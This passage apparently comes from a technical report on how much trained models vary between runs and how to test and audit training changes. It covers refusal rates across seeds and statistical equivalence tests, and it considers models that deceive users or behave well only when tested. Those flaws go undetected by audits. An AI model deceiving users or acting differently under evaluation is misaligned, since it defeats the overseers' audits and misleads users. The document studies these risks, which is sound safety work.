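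(1/n²) × the sum of eᵢ × (1 − eᵢ) over all images.

This formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the experiment gave 0.149. From the small excess, Jordan estimates how much the runs would differ on an unlimited supply of new images. That standard deviation is an estimated 0.033 points, or about one mistake in every 3,000 images.

This holds only if the training runs are long enough. After four passes through the data, the estimated standard deviation on new images was 0.52 points, so some of those models really were better than others.

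Kim and colleagues found a similarly small spread in the loss of language models. For each choice of what to vary, they trained five models with 300 million weights on 200 million tokens.

| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of the loss |
|---|---|
| Starting weights and data order | 0.0082 |
| Starting weights only | 0.0076 |
| Data order only | 0.0072 |

The loss was about 3.6, according to the curve that Kim and colleagues fitted to their results, so the spread is roughly 0.2% of the loss. The differences between the three rows are not meaningful, because with five runs the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. The table does show that either source of randomness alone produces a spread about as large as both together.

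Models with nearly the same loss can make quite different predictions. Kim and colleagues combined three independently trained models by averaging their scores for each possible next token. Combining identical models would not have changed the loss, but here it fell from about 3.6 to below 3.43, a drop of about 20 times the standard deviation between single models.

For image generators, the spread in overall quality is somewhat larger. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez trained the same generator 25 times and scored each trained model on ten fresh sets of 50,000 images. They used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones and is lower for better generators. The average FID was 34.74. The standard deviation was 0.44 (1.3% of the average) between trained models but only 0.14 between sets of images from the same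 model, so scoring one model many times misses most of the variation.

More training and larger models did not make the scores more consistent. Across four model sizes and every checkpoint from 200,000 to 2 million steps, the standard deviation stayed between 0.7% and 2.1% of the mean. Differences of this size between runs can look like a major advance. For the largest model, the best run scored as high after 1 million steps as the worst run did after 2 million, with no change to the training procedure.

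### Abilities that only some runs acquire

A standard deviation summarizes scores well when they cluster around one value. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports cases where scores form two clusters, so hardly any of the models score near the average.

For one task, addition, Zhao and colleagues trained small language models on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes, one group of runs generalised well to the longer numbers and another group mostly failed. The scoring counted an answer as right only if every digit was correct, which can make a small difference look like a large one. Zhao and colleagues therefore also used a continuous score, the model's largest error on any single token of the answer, and the runs still formed two groups.

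The second task, in English grammar, was to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" Two rules fit such examples. A model could move the main auxiliary verb to the front, which is correct, or move the first auxiliary verb in the sentence. The rules differ on a sentence like "The dog that can swim will bark", where the second rule produces "Can the dog that swim will bark?" None of the question examples in training distinguished the rules, though some of the other training sentences favoured one or the other.

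When the models had six layers and the other sentences mostly favoured the correct rule, most of the 80 runs scored 100% on the sentences that distinguish the two rules, and some scored 0%. The scores still formed two clusters when all the other sentences favoured the correct rule. Three-layer models mostly scored around 70%, apparently because they were too small to learn either rule consistently.

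The third experiment used Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open language model with about half a billion weights. Pretraining it 80 times would have taken too much compute, so Zhao and colleagues made 80 versions by replacing the weights in its last attention layer and output layer with random ones. They then trained each version further on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions.

| Share of questions in the further training | Result across 80 versions |
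|---|---|
| 5% | Most score near 0% |
| 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or above |
| More than 20% | All score around 25% or above |

Guessing among four options gives 25%, so a score near zero means the model didn't answer in the required format. The clusters mostly reflect whether a version had relearned the format, a modest ability. A larger version of the model, with 1.5 billion weights, relearned the format every time with 10% questions. The 80 versions also shared most of their starting weights, so the experiment does not show how much 80 full pretraining runs would differ.

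The distribution of training loss across seeds had a single smooth peak, so a developer who compared only the loss would not have known that some models could answer the questions and others could not. The two clusters are a real instance of the earlier example in which half of all models always comply with a request and half never do.

Zhao and colleagues use these results to explain why abilities sometimes seem to appear suddenly as models grow. The probability that a run acquires the ability may rise gradually with size, but a developer who trains one model per size sees only failures and then a success. On this account, runs vary most in the abilities that models are just becoming large enough to learn.

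### Refusal after fine-tuning

Safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, and later fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken this. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested how much this weakening depends on the seed. They fine-tuned models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights on two general-purpose datasets, five times for each combination of model and dataset. They gave each model 440 unsafe requests and recorded the share it fulfilled, which they call the harmfulness score.

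Fine-tuning raised the score substantially for every combination of model and dataset, but how much it rose varied with the seed. In the most extreme case, the 1-billion-weight model scored from 0.73 to 0.82, depending on the seed, after four passes through one dataset.

Some of that range probably comes from sampling the answers rather than from training. Fraser and colleagues describe the case while discussing answers generated at a temperature of 0.7, where testing the same model twice also gives different scores. If each request were an independent coin flip, the scores from five tests of one model would typically span about 0.05. They would span less if the model almost always refused some requests and almost always fulfilled others. The range of 0.09 is also the largest of many they examined. Scores still varied between seeds at a temperature of zero, which involves no sampling.

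On average, a higher temperature made the smaller model more harmful. But results varied between fine-tuned models, and the ranges for the two temperatures overlapped so much that a researcher with only one fine-tuned model could have found that a higher temperature reduced harmfulness.

### Refusal across pretraining runs

Fraser and colleagues changed the seed only after pretraining, whereas Chang and colleagues studied the effect of repeating pretraining itself. They started with 75 language models of 1 billion weights each, pretrained on 25 collections of data (data recipes) with three seeds per recipe. They then made two versions of each model by applying the same safety training with the examples in a different order, for a total of 150 models.

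Each model answered each of 3,212 prompts 20 times, and a classifier labelled each answer as a refusal or not. A model's profile is the list of its non-refusal rates on all the prompts. Chang and colleagues computed the correlation between the profiles of every pair of models.

With only 20 answers per prompt, even two identical models would not correlate perfectly. To correct for this, Chang and colleagues estimated each model's reliability ρ by comparing the profile from half of its answers with the profile from the other half. They then divided the correlation r between models a and b by the square root of the product of their reliabilities:

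corrected correlation = r / √(ρₐ × ρ_b).

If both reliabilities were 0.96, for example, a measured correlation of 0.78 would become 0.81.

| What the two models share | Corrected correlation | Prompts that one model answers at least 90% of the time and the other does too |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

Two models from the same pretraining run have almost the same profile, whatever the order of their safety training. A new pretraining run on the same data lowers the correlation between profiles by 0.173, and using different data lowers it by only a further 0.032. The correlations ranked in the same order in all 25 data recipes.

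A model's profile is distinctive enough to identify its pretraining run. Chang and colleagues took one model from each of the 75 pretraining runs and tried to match it to the other model from that run by comparing profiles. They succeeded all 75 times, and 98% of the time when they used only 50 random prompts. When a model's run was not among the references, they could identify its data recipe for only 24 of 50 models, though guessing would have been right for about two.

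The differences also affect which types of prompts look hardest for a model to refuse. Some of the prompts fall into 91 types. The type that a model refused least often was the same in 67% of pairs after a new round of safety training, but in only 27% after a new pretraining run.

#### How often models refuse

The data recipe matters much more for how often a model refuses than for which prompts it refuses. Chang and colleagues found that the data recipe accounted for 49% of the variance in models' average non-refusal rates, the pretraining run within the recipe for 32%, and the order of the safety training for 19%. These estimates are rough, and the 95% interval for the data recipe's share runs from 12% to 70%.

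The order of the safety training can affect the average but barely affect the profile, because a shift that affects all prompts equally doesn't change a correlation. Two models can refuse the same prompts least often even if one of them refuses every prompt more often than the other.

Among models trained with the same data recipe, the average rate varied from model to model with a standard deviation of 3.44 percentage points. The recipes' averages varied about as much, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. Chang and colleagues therefore got the order of two recipes wrong 23.4% of the time when they compared one model from each, judging by the average of all six models per recipe.

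#### Repeating a run from its own seed

Chang and colleagues also compared profiles for the rerun mentioned earlier, which used the original seed but ended with very different weights, and for a second rerun like it. The reruns' profiles correlated with the original's at 0.844, which is closer to the 0.814 for different pretraining seeds than to the 0.985 for two models from one run with this data recipe. This suggests that the seed alone does not determine a model's behaviour. The two reruns correlated with each other at only 0.851, even though they used the same hardware and software.

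Sharing only the initial weights or only the data order, both of which the seed determines, made no detectable difference to how similar two models were. In either case the models correlated at 0.822, against 0.823 for comparable models that shared neither. The similarity between two models from one pretraining run therefore seems to come from the pretrained weights they both started from, and very little from the seed.

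Hardware effects changed the image generators less. When Dufour and colleagues retrained one of them 24 times from the same seed, the weights ended up about 5% to 6% apart, but the standard deviation of FID, an overall quality score, was only 0.047, less than the variation from drawing new images. FID can miss differences that a profile of 3,212 prompts would reveal, but that cannot fully explain the small spread, because changing the seeds moved FID about nine times as much. Hardware effects evidently produce something close to a new draw from the distribution of trained models in some training procedures, and a slightly altered copy of the same model in others.

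#### How far the refusal results can be trusted

The classifier is one weak point, because it missed many refusals. It gave an average non-refusal rate of 53%, which Chang and colleagues corrected to 28% after an audit. Such errors could exaggerate the similarity of two models that give nearly identical answers, so two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models themselves, without knowing which model had produced each one. With their labels, the correlation was still higher between models from the same run than between models from different runs, by 0.156 (95% interval 0.036 to 0.294). With the classifier's labels for the same answers, the difference was 0.203. The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

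Changing the safety data also had little effect. When Chang and colleagues replaced the safety examples for three of the pretraining runs, the gap between the two kinds of pair was 0.178, compared with 0.175 before.

All the models belong to one family and had the same style of safety training. The relative importance of pretraining may differ for other properties. Chang and colleagues cite earlier work on BERT in which changing the fine-tuning seed affected the model's answers on ordinary language tasks more than changing the pretraining seed did.

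### What varies and what does not

Average loss and accuracy are nearly constant across runs when training is stable and the test data resembles the training data. They vary more as the test data becomes less similar. Jordan trained 1,000 classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and estimated how much their true accuracy varied. The standard deviation was 0.034 percentage points on new photographs of the same kind and 0.257 points on sketches of the same objects.

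A likely explanation is that training pushes every run towards low error on familiar inputs, but many different functions fit the training data about equally well and give different outputs on inputs the data doesn't cover. The grammar experiment shows this most clearly because its two functions are known. Refusal may be similar, since safety training covers only a small part of what people might ask.

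If training is unstable, models from the same procedure can differ in accuracy even on familiar inputs. Jordan fine-tuned two versions of BERT 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The estimated standard deviation in true accuracy across runs was 0.21 percentage points for the smaller version and 2.08 for the larger one.

Individual answers vary much more between runs than averages do. The image that 36.2% of Jordan's runs classified correctly is an ordinary test image, and the runs that got it wrong were no worse overall. Similarly, a developer can usually predict the next run's loss closely and its average refusal rate to within several percentage points, but will often be wrong about which unusual prompts it refuses.

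### Larger models and unmeasured properties

The largest models in Chang and colleagues' comparison have 1 billion weights, far fewer than the most capable systems. Cost is the main obstacle to comparing larger models. They cite a project that pretrained ten models with 7 billion weights, each taking about 15,000 hours on an A100, an AI chip. Frontier models require vastly more computing, and a company has little reason to train the same one several times.

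The smaller experiments give mixed results on whether models differ less as they get larger. The larger Qwen model answered questions more consistently than the smaller one, but the relative spread in image quality did not shrink as the generators grew. In Chang and colleagues' study, a new pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.204 for models with 150 million weights, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion. These figures come from a single data recipe, so the lower value for the largest models is weak evidence of a trend. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which performance on unfamiliar inputs still varied considerably between runs of larger models.

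Besides the difference in size, Chang and colleagues stopped training before the reinforcement-learning stages that the developers of a similar model had used. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own rollouts, so an early difference between two runs also changes their later training data. This could make the models differ more, or a consistent reward could push them towards the same behaviour.

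None of these experiments measured a model's values, whether it deceives its users, or whether it exploits flaws in the scoring rule during reinforcement learning (known as reward hacking). The grammar results give some reason, by analogy, to expect these properties to vary. If the training data fits both an honest model and one that behaves well only when it expects a test, different runs could produce different ones. The amount of variation could be anything from negligible to very large. A few runs would also reveal little about a rare fault. If 5% of the models from a procedure deceived their users, five runs would produce no such model 77% of the time.

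## Testing whether two training procedures produce the same distribution

When there is no proof that a change to training preserves the distribution over trained models, developers can train models with the old and new procedures and compare them. This is a standard statistical problem, except that each observation is expensive because it requires a complete training run.

### Runs are the observations

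Asking each model more questions is no substitute for training more models. In the refusal experiments of Chang and colleagues, the average rate varied between models trained on the same data with a standard deviation of 3.44 percentage points. Suppose a developer trains one model with each procedure, collects 10,000 answers from each, and finds a gap of 5 points. Sampling the answers adds a standard error of at most 0.7 points to the difference, so the gap shows that the two models differ. It doesn't show that the procedures differ, because two runs of the baseline would often be as far apart.

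A permutation test correctly treats each training run as one observation and assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. Suppose the developer trains five models with each procedure and scores all ten. If the two procedures produce the same distribution, each of the 252 ways to divide the ten models into two groups of five is equally likely, so the models from the new procedure have a 1 in 252 chance of taking the top five places. With three runs of each procedure, there are only 20 divisions. Complete separation in either direction then has a 1 in 10 chance of arising by luck, so a two-sided test can't reach the usual 5% threshold.

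### How many runs a comparison takes

Suppose a developer trains n models and finds none with a certain fault. If a share r of all models had the fault, the chance of this result would be (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on r is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

After 10 clean runs the limit is 26%, and after 300 clean runs it is about 1%.

Comparing two rates takes more runs. Let p₁ be the share of faulty models under the baseline and p₂ the share after the change. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference (its power), the number of runs of each procedure is about

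7.85 × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The last column of the table uses the figure of 15,000 A100-hours for one model with 7 billion weights, which Chang and colleagues cite.

| Share of faulty models, before and after | Runs of each procedure | A100-hours for both |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 200 | 6 million |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 | 69 million |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 | 705 million |

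The middle row would take 10,000 of these chips more than nine months. The calculation also assumes that the developer can recognise a faulty model with certainty.

Changes in an average are much easier to detect when the score varies little between runs. Each procedure needs about 15.7 × (σ/Δ)² runs, where σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the shift to detect. With the spread in loss that Kim and colleagues measured, roughly a dozen runs of each procedure would detect a shift of 0.01, or about 0.3% of the loss. Detecting a one-point shift in the average refusal rate would take about 190 runs of each.

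Small models can be trained thousands of times. Jordan, for example, trained 60,000 image classifiers. A developer could test a change on small models first, but would have to assume that it affects large ones in the same way. The effects of data order that Elgaar and Amiri measured generally shrank as models grew, so a change that fails the test on small models may be harmless on large ones. It is also possible that a change that passes on small models would fail on large ones.

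### MLPerf's check on convergence

MLPerf Training, a competition to train given models to a target quality in the shortest time, already includes a convergence check. MLCommons, the industry consortium that runs it, lets companies in the "Closed" division rewrite the software but requires them to use the same model as the reference version. If a submission reaches the target with less data than the reference, it may be faster because the training was changed rather than because the computing is faster.

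According to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, if a submission reaches the target in fewer epochs than the reference with the same settings, the organisers normalise its result to the expected number of epochs. For example, if the reference needs ten epochs and a submission needs nine, taking 90 minutes, the submission counts as taking 100 minutes. Companies must also run each benchmark several times, and the organisers drop the fastest and slowest results and average the rest.

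The expected number comes from repeated reference runs. MLCommons' *Contributing*, a guide for people who write the reference versions, calls for at least two reference runs for every run a submission needs. Most benchmarks need 10 runs per submission, but the one based on Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion weights, needs only three because of the cost. The guide also calls for reference runs at three or more batch sizes. This matters because quadrupling the batch size on the Llama benchmark, from 1,152 to 4,608, raised the amount of data needed by 56%.

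In the reference runs for that benchmark, the amount of data needed varied by 3% to 4% of its average. With a spread of 4%, comparing the average of three new runs with the average of six reference runs would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 8%, by the usual formula. Some smaller benchmarks vary more. Fine-tuning Llama 2 70B, for example, gave a spread of 8% to 10%.

This check ignores slower learning, which is fine in a race because slow learning hurts only the company that submitted the entry. Someone who wants to preserve the model distribution would need to catch slower learning too. The check also measures only how quickly models reach one quality score, and models that reach it equally quickly may differ in everything else.

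### Whether one model is typical

*Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (Banerjee, Marrinan and colleagues, 2024) examines more of a model's output than its accuracy. The main experiments use small networks that classify pictures as vehicles or animals. The network gives each picture a score for each class, and the difference between the two scores is called the logit gap. The sign of the gap gives the network's answer, and its size shows how confident the network is.

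The test compares one candidate model with a reference group from the same procedure.

1. For each model in the group, it computes the share of test pictures with a logit gap of at most t, for every value of t. Averaging these curves over the group gives the reference curve.
2. It computes the same curve for the candidate, using different test pictures.
3. It finds the largest vertical distance between the two curves. This is the statistic of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, a standard way to compare two samples without assuming a particular shape for their distributions.
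4. If the distance exceeds a threshold, it gives less weight to a small fraction α of the candidate's results, choosing them so as to bring the curves as close together as possible. It raises α until the distance falls below the threshold.

The final α, averaged over many resamplings of the test pictures, measures how unusual the candidate is. With 4,000 pictures on each side and a 1% false-alarm rate, the threshold is about 0.036. Step 4 is needed because, with many test pictures, the ordinary test rejects models over differences too small to matter.

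Banerjee and colleagues found that comparing accuracy can miss unusual models. Two of their networks had accuracies of 91.58% and 91.57%, but the first needed an α of 0.005 and the second needed 0.134. The second also disagreed more often with the combined prediction of the other networks. In an earlier experiment, Banerjee and colleagues followed 100 networks through training and found that the networks' logit gaps kept moving closer to those of the group after accuracy had largely stopped improving.

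They also asked how many runs it takes to represent a procedure. They averaged the logit gaps of several networks and compared the result with a reference group of 800. The α was 0.05 or less for 77% of the averages over three networks, and for all 500 averages they tried over 30 networks. They therefore advise exploring at least 30 seeds, although the right number presumably depends on the task and the 0.05 threshold.

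The test was designed to check whether one model is typical of one procedure. Its observations are pictures, so a rejection shows that the candidate model is unusual, but not that its procedure is. To compare two procedures, a developer could compute α for many new models and for baseline models left out of the reference group, then compare the two sets of values with a permutation test. The new models' values could be too low as well as too high. For example, if a change made every run produce nearly the same, very typical model, each model would pass the original test even though most of the variation had disappeared.

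The curves also don't show which picture produced which gap. If the test were applied to refusals, it could not distinguish two models that each refuse half of all prompts but never refuse the same one. Comparing profiles, as Chang and colleagues do, would detect the difference.

### The climate modellers' ensemble test

Climate models pose a similar problem because their simulated weather is chaotic. A new compiler or computer rounds differently, and soon every number in the simulation differs, even if the climate is the same. *A new ensemble-based consistency test for the Community Earth System Model* (Baker, Hammerling and colleagues, 2015) therefore describes a test of whether new runs are statistically distinguishable from an ensemble, a large set of runs of the accepted version, instead of requiring identical output.

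They built the ensemble from 151 one-year simulations that differed only in their starting temperatures, by around one part in 10¹⁴. From each run they took the global averages of 120 variables. They then used principal component analysis to replace these variables, many of which were correlated, with uncorrelated combinations. A combination can reveal a broken relationship, such as air that is unusually dry for its temperature, even when each variable alone is within its normal range.

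The developers of a change then run the new version three times. A combination fails if its value in at least two of the three runs is more than two standard deviations from the ensemble's average, and the change fails if at least three of the 50 main combinations fail. An unchanged model fails about 0.5% of the time.

A version for training could use a model's scores on many behaviours in place of the climate variables. Training the ensemble would take the most compute, but developers could reuse it for every later change to the same baseline. Three new runs would be enough to catch a large shift in typical behaviour, but would provide little evidence about a rare fault or a change in the spread. For example, three copies of one typical model would pass the test even though they have no spread at all.

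In *Nine time steps*, Milroy, Baker and colleagues (2018) greatly reduced the computation needed for the climate test by showing that nine steps of the atmosphere model, a few simulated hours, were enough to expose many errors. Short training runs could likewise catch faulty arithmetic early. But they would miss slower effects, such as the differences between data orders that Elgaar and Amiri saw only after tens of billions of tokens, or the seed bug in SmolLM3, which left the training loss looking normal.

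### Failing to find a difference

A test that finds no difference may have used too few runs. Suppose a developer trains five models with each procedure, and none of the five from the old procedure has a certain fault. Under Fisher's exact test, the standard test for such small counts, the difference is significant at the 5% level only if at least four of the five new models have the fault. A developer who wants a change to pass therefore has a reason to train fewer models for the comparison.

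Unlike a standard significance test, which starts from the assumption of no difference, an equivalence test starts from the assumption that the difference is unacceptably large. The developer first states a margin, which is the largest acceptable difference. In the usual version, the change passes if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within that margin. With too few runs, the interval is too wide and the change fails.

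Showing that two procedures' average refusal rates differ by less than 3 points takes about 23 runs of each, given the spread that Chang and colleagues measured. Showing that they differ by less than 1 point takes about 200. These numbers of runs give an 80% chance of passing the test if the true averages are equal. If 1% of models have a fault under both procedures, showing that the rate has risen by less than one point takes roughly 1,200 runs of each.

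Choosing the margin requires a judgement about harm, which no statistical method can supply. The margin also has to suit each property, and for rare faults it has to be far smaller than one point.

Testing many properties requires even more runs. If a developer tests 100 behaviours for differences at the 5% level, an unchanged procedure will fail five of the tests on average. Lowering the false-alarm rate for each test to 0.05% keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but takes about 2.4 times as many runs for the same power.

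### Differences outside the measurements

No practical number of runs can establish that two procedures match on every property. Suppose the baseline is equally likely to produce any of 10³⁰ models, and the new procedure is equally likely to produce any of only half of them. The total variation distance between the two distributions is then 0.5. But a thousand runs of each would almost certainly produce 2,000 different models, just as they would if the distributions were equal. A tester would notice the change only by measuring a property that differs between the two halves.

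Changes that should leave every run exactly as it was are an exception. If each of 300 randomly chosen seeds yields the same model, bit for bit, before and after the change, then with 95% confidence at most about 1% of seeds yield different models. By the coupling bound, the total variation distance between the two distributions is then also at most about 1%, and this bound covers properties that nobody has measured. The method requires repeatable computing, and it does not work for a change like speculative decoding, which gives most seeds a different model.

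Inspecting one finished model gives even weaker evidence. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2022) show in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that training with a certain record and training without it can lead to the same weights, or nearly the same. The weights therefore cannot prove a company's claim that it trained a model without that record.

Thudi and colleagues base their argument on the fact that each training step depends on an average over a batch. Suppose a batch contains two records: the deleted one, which would move a weight by 3, and another, which would move it by 1. The average is 2, so two other records that would each move the weight by 2 give the same step. By searching for a suitable replacement batch at every step, someone can build a plausible training history that omits the deleted record and ends at almost the same model. In experiments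 with image classifiers, the replacement steps came very close to the original ones. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is a property of the algorithm a company runs, so an auditor has to examine the process.

The same reasoning applies to any change of training procedure. A single model can sometimes rule out a procedure. In the toy learner, for example, a final weight of 1 rules out sorting upwards. If both procedures can produce the model, the strength of the evidence depends on how probable the model was under each, and nobody can compute those probabilities for real networks.

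### Checking a proof piece by piece

A proof that two training procedures produce the same distribution over trained models requires no full training runs and covers properties that no one has measured, but it applies to real training only if the code meets the proof's assumptions. Developers can test many of those assumptions separately, and these tests take little compute because each observation is a token or a shuffle instead of a trained model.

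The three-token example in the opening section shows how few samples a test of the code can need. If the code drew replacements from p instead of from the positive part of p − q, token A would come up 35% of the time instead of 50%. A test would need about 85 sampled tokens to detect an error of that size with 80% power, and a computer can sample millions. For a shuffle, a developer can run the code a few hundred times on four items and count how often each of the 24 orders appears. This would expose the flaw in the formula that Marin first used, which can produce only eight of those orders.

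Component tests can miss faults in how components interact, such as the shared seed in SmolLM3, a loader that trains on whichever example arrives first, or old rollouts used as drafts under the standard accept-reject rule. To catch them, someone has to trace each random choice through the program, check that it has the independence the proof requires, and test how often choices occur together as well as separately.

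Rounding is harder to check this way, because it is hard to predict what effect a small numerical difference in one component will have after a million steps. Full runs help with this and can also reveal a large fault that the component tests missed. A handful of runs can be enough if the proof and the component tests already cover the change, because the runs don't have to establish equality alone.

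## What the guarantee says about one deployed model

Suppose a developer proves that a change to training preserves the distribution over trained models, and checks that the code meets the proof's assumptions. The developer then trains a single model with the new procedure and releases it to millions of people. The proof concerns all the models that training could have produced, but the users use only one of them.

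### From the distribution to the model

The argument applies to any flaw that depends only on a model's weights, such as a tendency to deceive users in some unusual situation. It has three premises.

1. A run of the baseline procedure has some probability r of yielding a model with the flaw.
2. The changed procedure is equal in distribution to the baseline.
3. The deployed model comes from one run of the changed procedure, and nobody picked it from several.

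So before the run, the probability that the model will have the flaw is r, the same as under the baseline. This holds even if nobody knows r.

Even when the distribution is preserved, the deployed model may differ from the one the baseline would have produced. In the toy learner, the final weight is 1, 2 or 4, with probability one third each. Suppose a weight of 4 does harm. Reversing every data order leaves the probability of harm at one third, but seeds that used to yield 1 now yield 4. If the developer used one of those seeds, the change caused the harm, in the sense that the harm would not have occurred without it. Just as many seeds went from 4 to 1, and nobody could have known in advance which kind the developer had.

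Nor does it follow that the model is good, because the new procedure yields flawed models as often as the baseline does.

### A change before the only run

Suppose that 2% of baseline models have a hidden flaw, and that the developer adopts the faster procedure before training anything. The developer's model has a 2% chance of having the flaw with either procedure, so the developer loses nothing by using the faster one.

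An audit can then lower the risk. Suppose the audit catches 90% of flawed models and never rejects a sound one. Out of 10,000 models, 200 have the flaw, and the audit catches 180 of them. The other 20 pass, along with all 9,800 sound models. The chance that a model that passes has the flaw is therefore 20 in 9,820, or about 0.2%.

This figure also depends on the training procedure, because the 90% is an average over the flawed models that the procedure tends to produce. A change could leave the share of flawed models at 2% but make their flaws harder to detect, and passing the audit would then be much weaker evidence that a model is sound. Equality in distribution rules this out because both procedures give every set of models the same probability, including the set of flawed models that would pass the audit. The developer can therefore audit the new model with the same methods and interpret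 the result in the same way.

The same reasoning applies when a developer has an audited model but must replace it anyway, for instance to add recent data. The old audit would have lapsed even without the change to training.

### Retraining an audited model

Replacing an audited model with a retrained one raises the risk, even if the two training procedures are equal in distribution. Suppose the developer switches to faster code, retrains the model with fresh random choices and releases the result in place of the old one. If the 2% rate is known, the old model's pass is no evidence about the new model. The risk goes back up from 0.2% to 2% and stays there until the new model passes its own audit.

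This can happen even when nobody changes the procedure. Cooper and colleagues describe a study by Qian and colleagues, who repeatedly trained models with identical procedures and the same software seed. Measures of fairness varied by up to 12.6% between the resulting models. In some cases, one model met a fairness threshold in US compliance rules and another violated it. An auditor who approved the compliant model could have been wrong to assume that a rerun would also comply.

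A bit-for-bit guarantee avoids the problem. If the new procedure produces exactly the same weights from the same seed, the new model is the audited model, and its risk is still 0.2%.

#### Runs that usually agree

Some changes leave the model the same for most seeds but not all. Suppose a developer knows that old and new runs with the same seed disagree with probability d, and that the two procedures are equal in distribution. Then the risk for the new model, given that the old one passed, is at most

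(0.002 + d/2) / 0.982.

The 0.982 is the probability that the old model passes. The 0.002 is the probability that it passes despite being flawed, in which case the new model may well have the same flaw. The term d/2 covers sound models that the change turns into flawed ones. It is half of d because the share of flawed models stays at 2%, so as many seeds must go from flawed to sound as from sound to flawed.

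| Relation between the new model and the audited one | Risk for the new model |
|---|---|
| Same weights | 0.2% |
| Runs disagree for 0.1% of seeds | At most 0.25% |
| Runs disagree for 1% of seeds | At most 0.7% |
| Independent runs | 2% |
| Independent runs, and the new model passes its own audit | 0.2% |

If the old model passed, the chance that the new model has the flaw is at most 0.02/0.982, or about 2.04%, however the two runs are related. This is because only 2% of new models have the flaw and 98.2% of old models pass.

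The bound is useful for planning, before the developer has compared the two models. After the comparison, the audit still applies if the weights are the same, but the bound no longer helps if they differ. If they differ for 100 of 10,000 seeds, for example, the change could turn 50 approved models into flawed ones and 50 rejected models into sound ones. The share of flawed models would stay the same, but every approved model that changed would now have the flaw. This outcome is unlikely, but only an audit of the new model can rule it out.

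Exact unlearning is a practical case because it often leaves the existing model in place. With the algorithms of Ullah and Arora, the share of requests that force a change depends roughly on ρ, the most that removing one record can change the model distribution. The distributions with and without the record may differ slightly, so the factor of one half no longer applies. If the algorithm changes the model for 1% of requests, the bound is 0.012/0.982, or about 1.2%. The company also knows when the algorithm has replaced its model, and therefore when to pay for another audit.

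#### What an old audit can still tell the developer

So far we have assumed that the 2% is known. If it isn't, auditing one model also provides evidence about the procedure, and that evidence does apply to later runs.

For example, suppose the developer thinks the procedure is equally likely to yield flawed models 2% or 50% of the time. Before any audit, the risk for a new model is 26%. A model from the better procedure passes the audit with probability 98.2%, and one from the worse procedure with probability 55%. If one model passes, the probability that the procedure is the better one rises from 50% to 64%. The risk is then 3.4% for the audited model and 19% for an independently retrained model. Equality in distribution lets the developer apply evidence about the old procedure to the new one, but most of the audit's reduction in risk applies only to the model that passed.

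Safety engineers have a similar problem when a system or its surroundings change. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) say that current practice often either reuses all the earlier evidence or discards it. They propose a method for carrying over part of it and illustrate it with a self-driving car that has driven safely through one winter and is about to drive in summer. The assessor is 80% confident that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 traffic scenarios in each season, and 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter. The method takes the most pessimistic result across every set of prior beliefs that fits these statements.

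After 200 summer scenarios without failures, the assessor can be 84.4% confident that the car fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios. Adding 1,000 winter scenarios without failures raises this confidence to about 89.9%. In another comparison, 1,000 winter scenarios provided about as much evidence as 120 summer ones.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues list retraining among the changes that raise this problem, but their example changes only the season, not the car. The earlier paper *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) does consider replacing the system, and describes how the approach can support claims about the new system if evidence suggests it is no worse than the old one.

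Equality in distribution shows that the new training procedure is no worse than the old one, but a particular retrained model may still be worse than the model it replaces. If two models are drawn independently from the same distribution, either is equally likely to be the worse one. Once the old model has passed an audit, the new one is more likely to be worse.

Some rules compare models rather than training procedures. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) excuses companies from publishing a summary of their safety report on a model if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The code specifies that comparisons between models refer to a single version of each, so a proof about two training procedures would not by itself show that one particular version is as safe as another.

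### The objection that a distribution tells us nothing about one case

Saying that a finished model has a 2% chance of having a flaw may seem pointless, because the model either has the flaw or does not. The mathematician Richard von Mises held a strong form of this view. He defined probability as the frequency of a result in an infinite sequence of trials and concluded that a single person has no probability of dying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* points out that his definition also rules out probabilities for any finite group, even a million people, so insurers could not use it to calculate the risks they cover.

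Most people making decisions need some degree of confidence about the case in front of them. The philosopher David Lewis proposed a rule for this, the Principal Principle. If someone knows an event's chance and has no better information, their confidence that it will happen should equal that chance. Someone who has seen a fair coin land heads has better information, so their confidence in heads should no longer be 50%.

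The rule fits the audit example well. Before anyone has examined the model, the 2% chance is the best guide to whether it has the flaw. A passed audit is better information, though imperfect, and lowers the chance to 0.2%. That figure depends on the initial 2%. If half of all models had the flaw, the same audit result would leave a risk of about 9%.

Even when a developer chooses the seed in advance, the share of flawed models across all seeds is still the best estimate of the chance that the resulting model is flawed. A developer may always use seed 42, for example, but if nobody has run the procedure with that seed, nobody knows whether it yields a flawed model.

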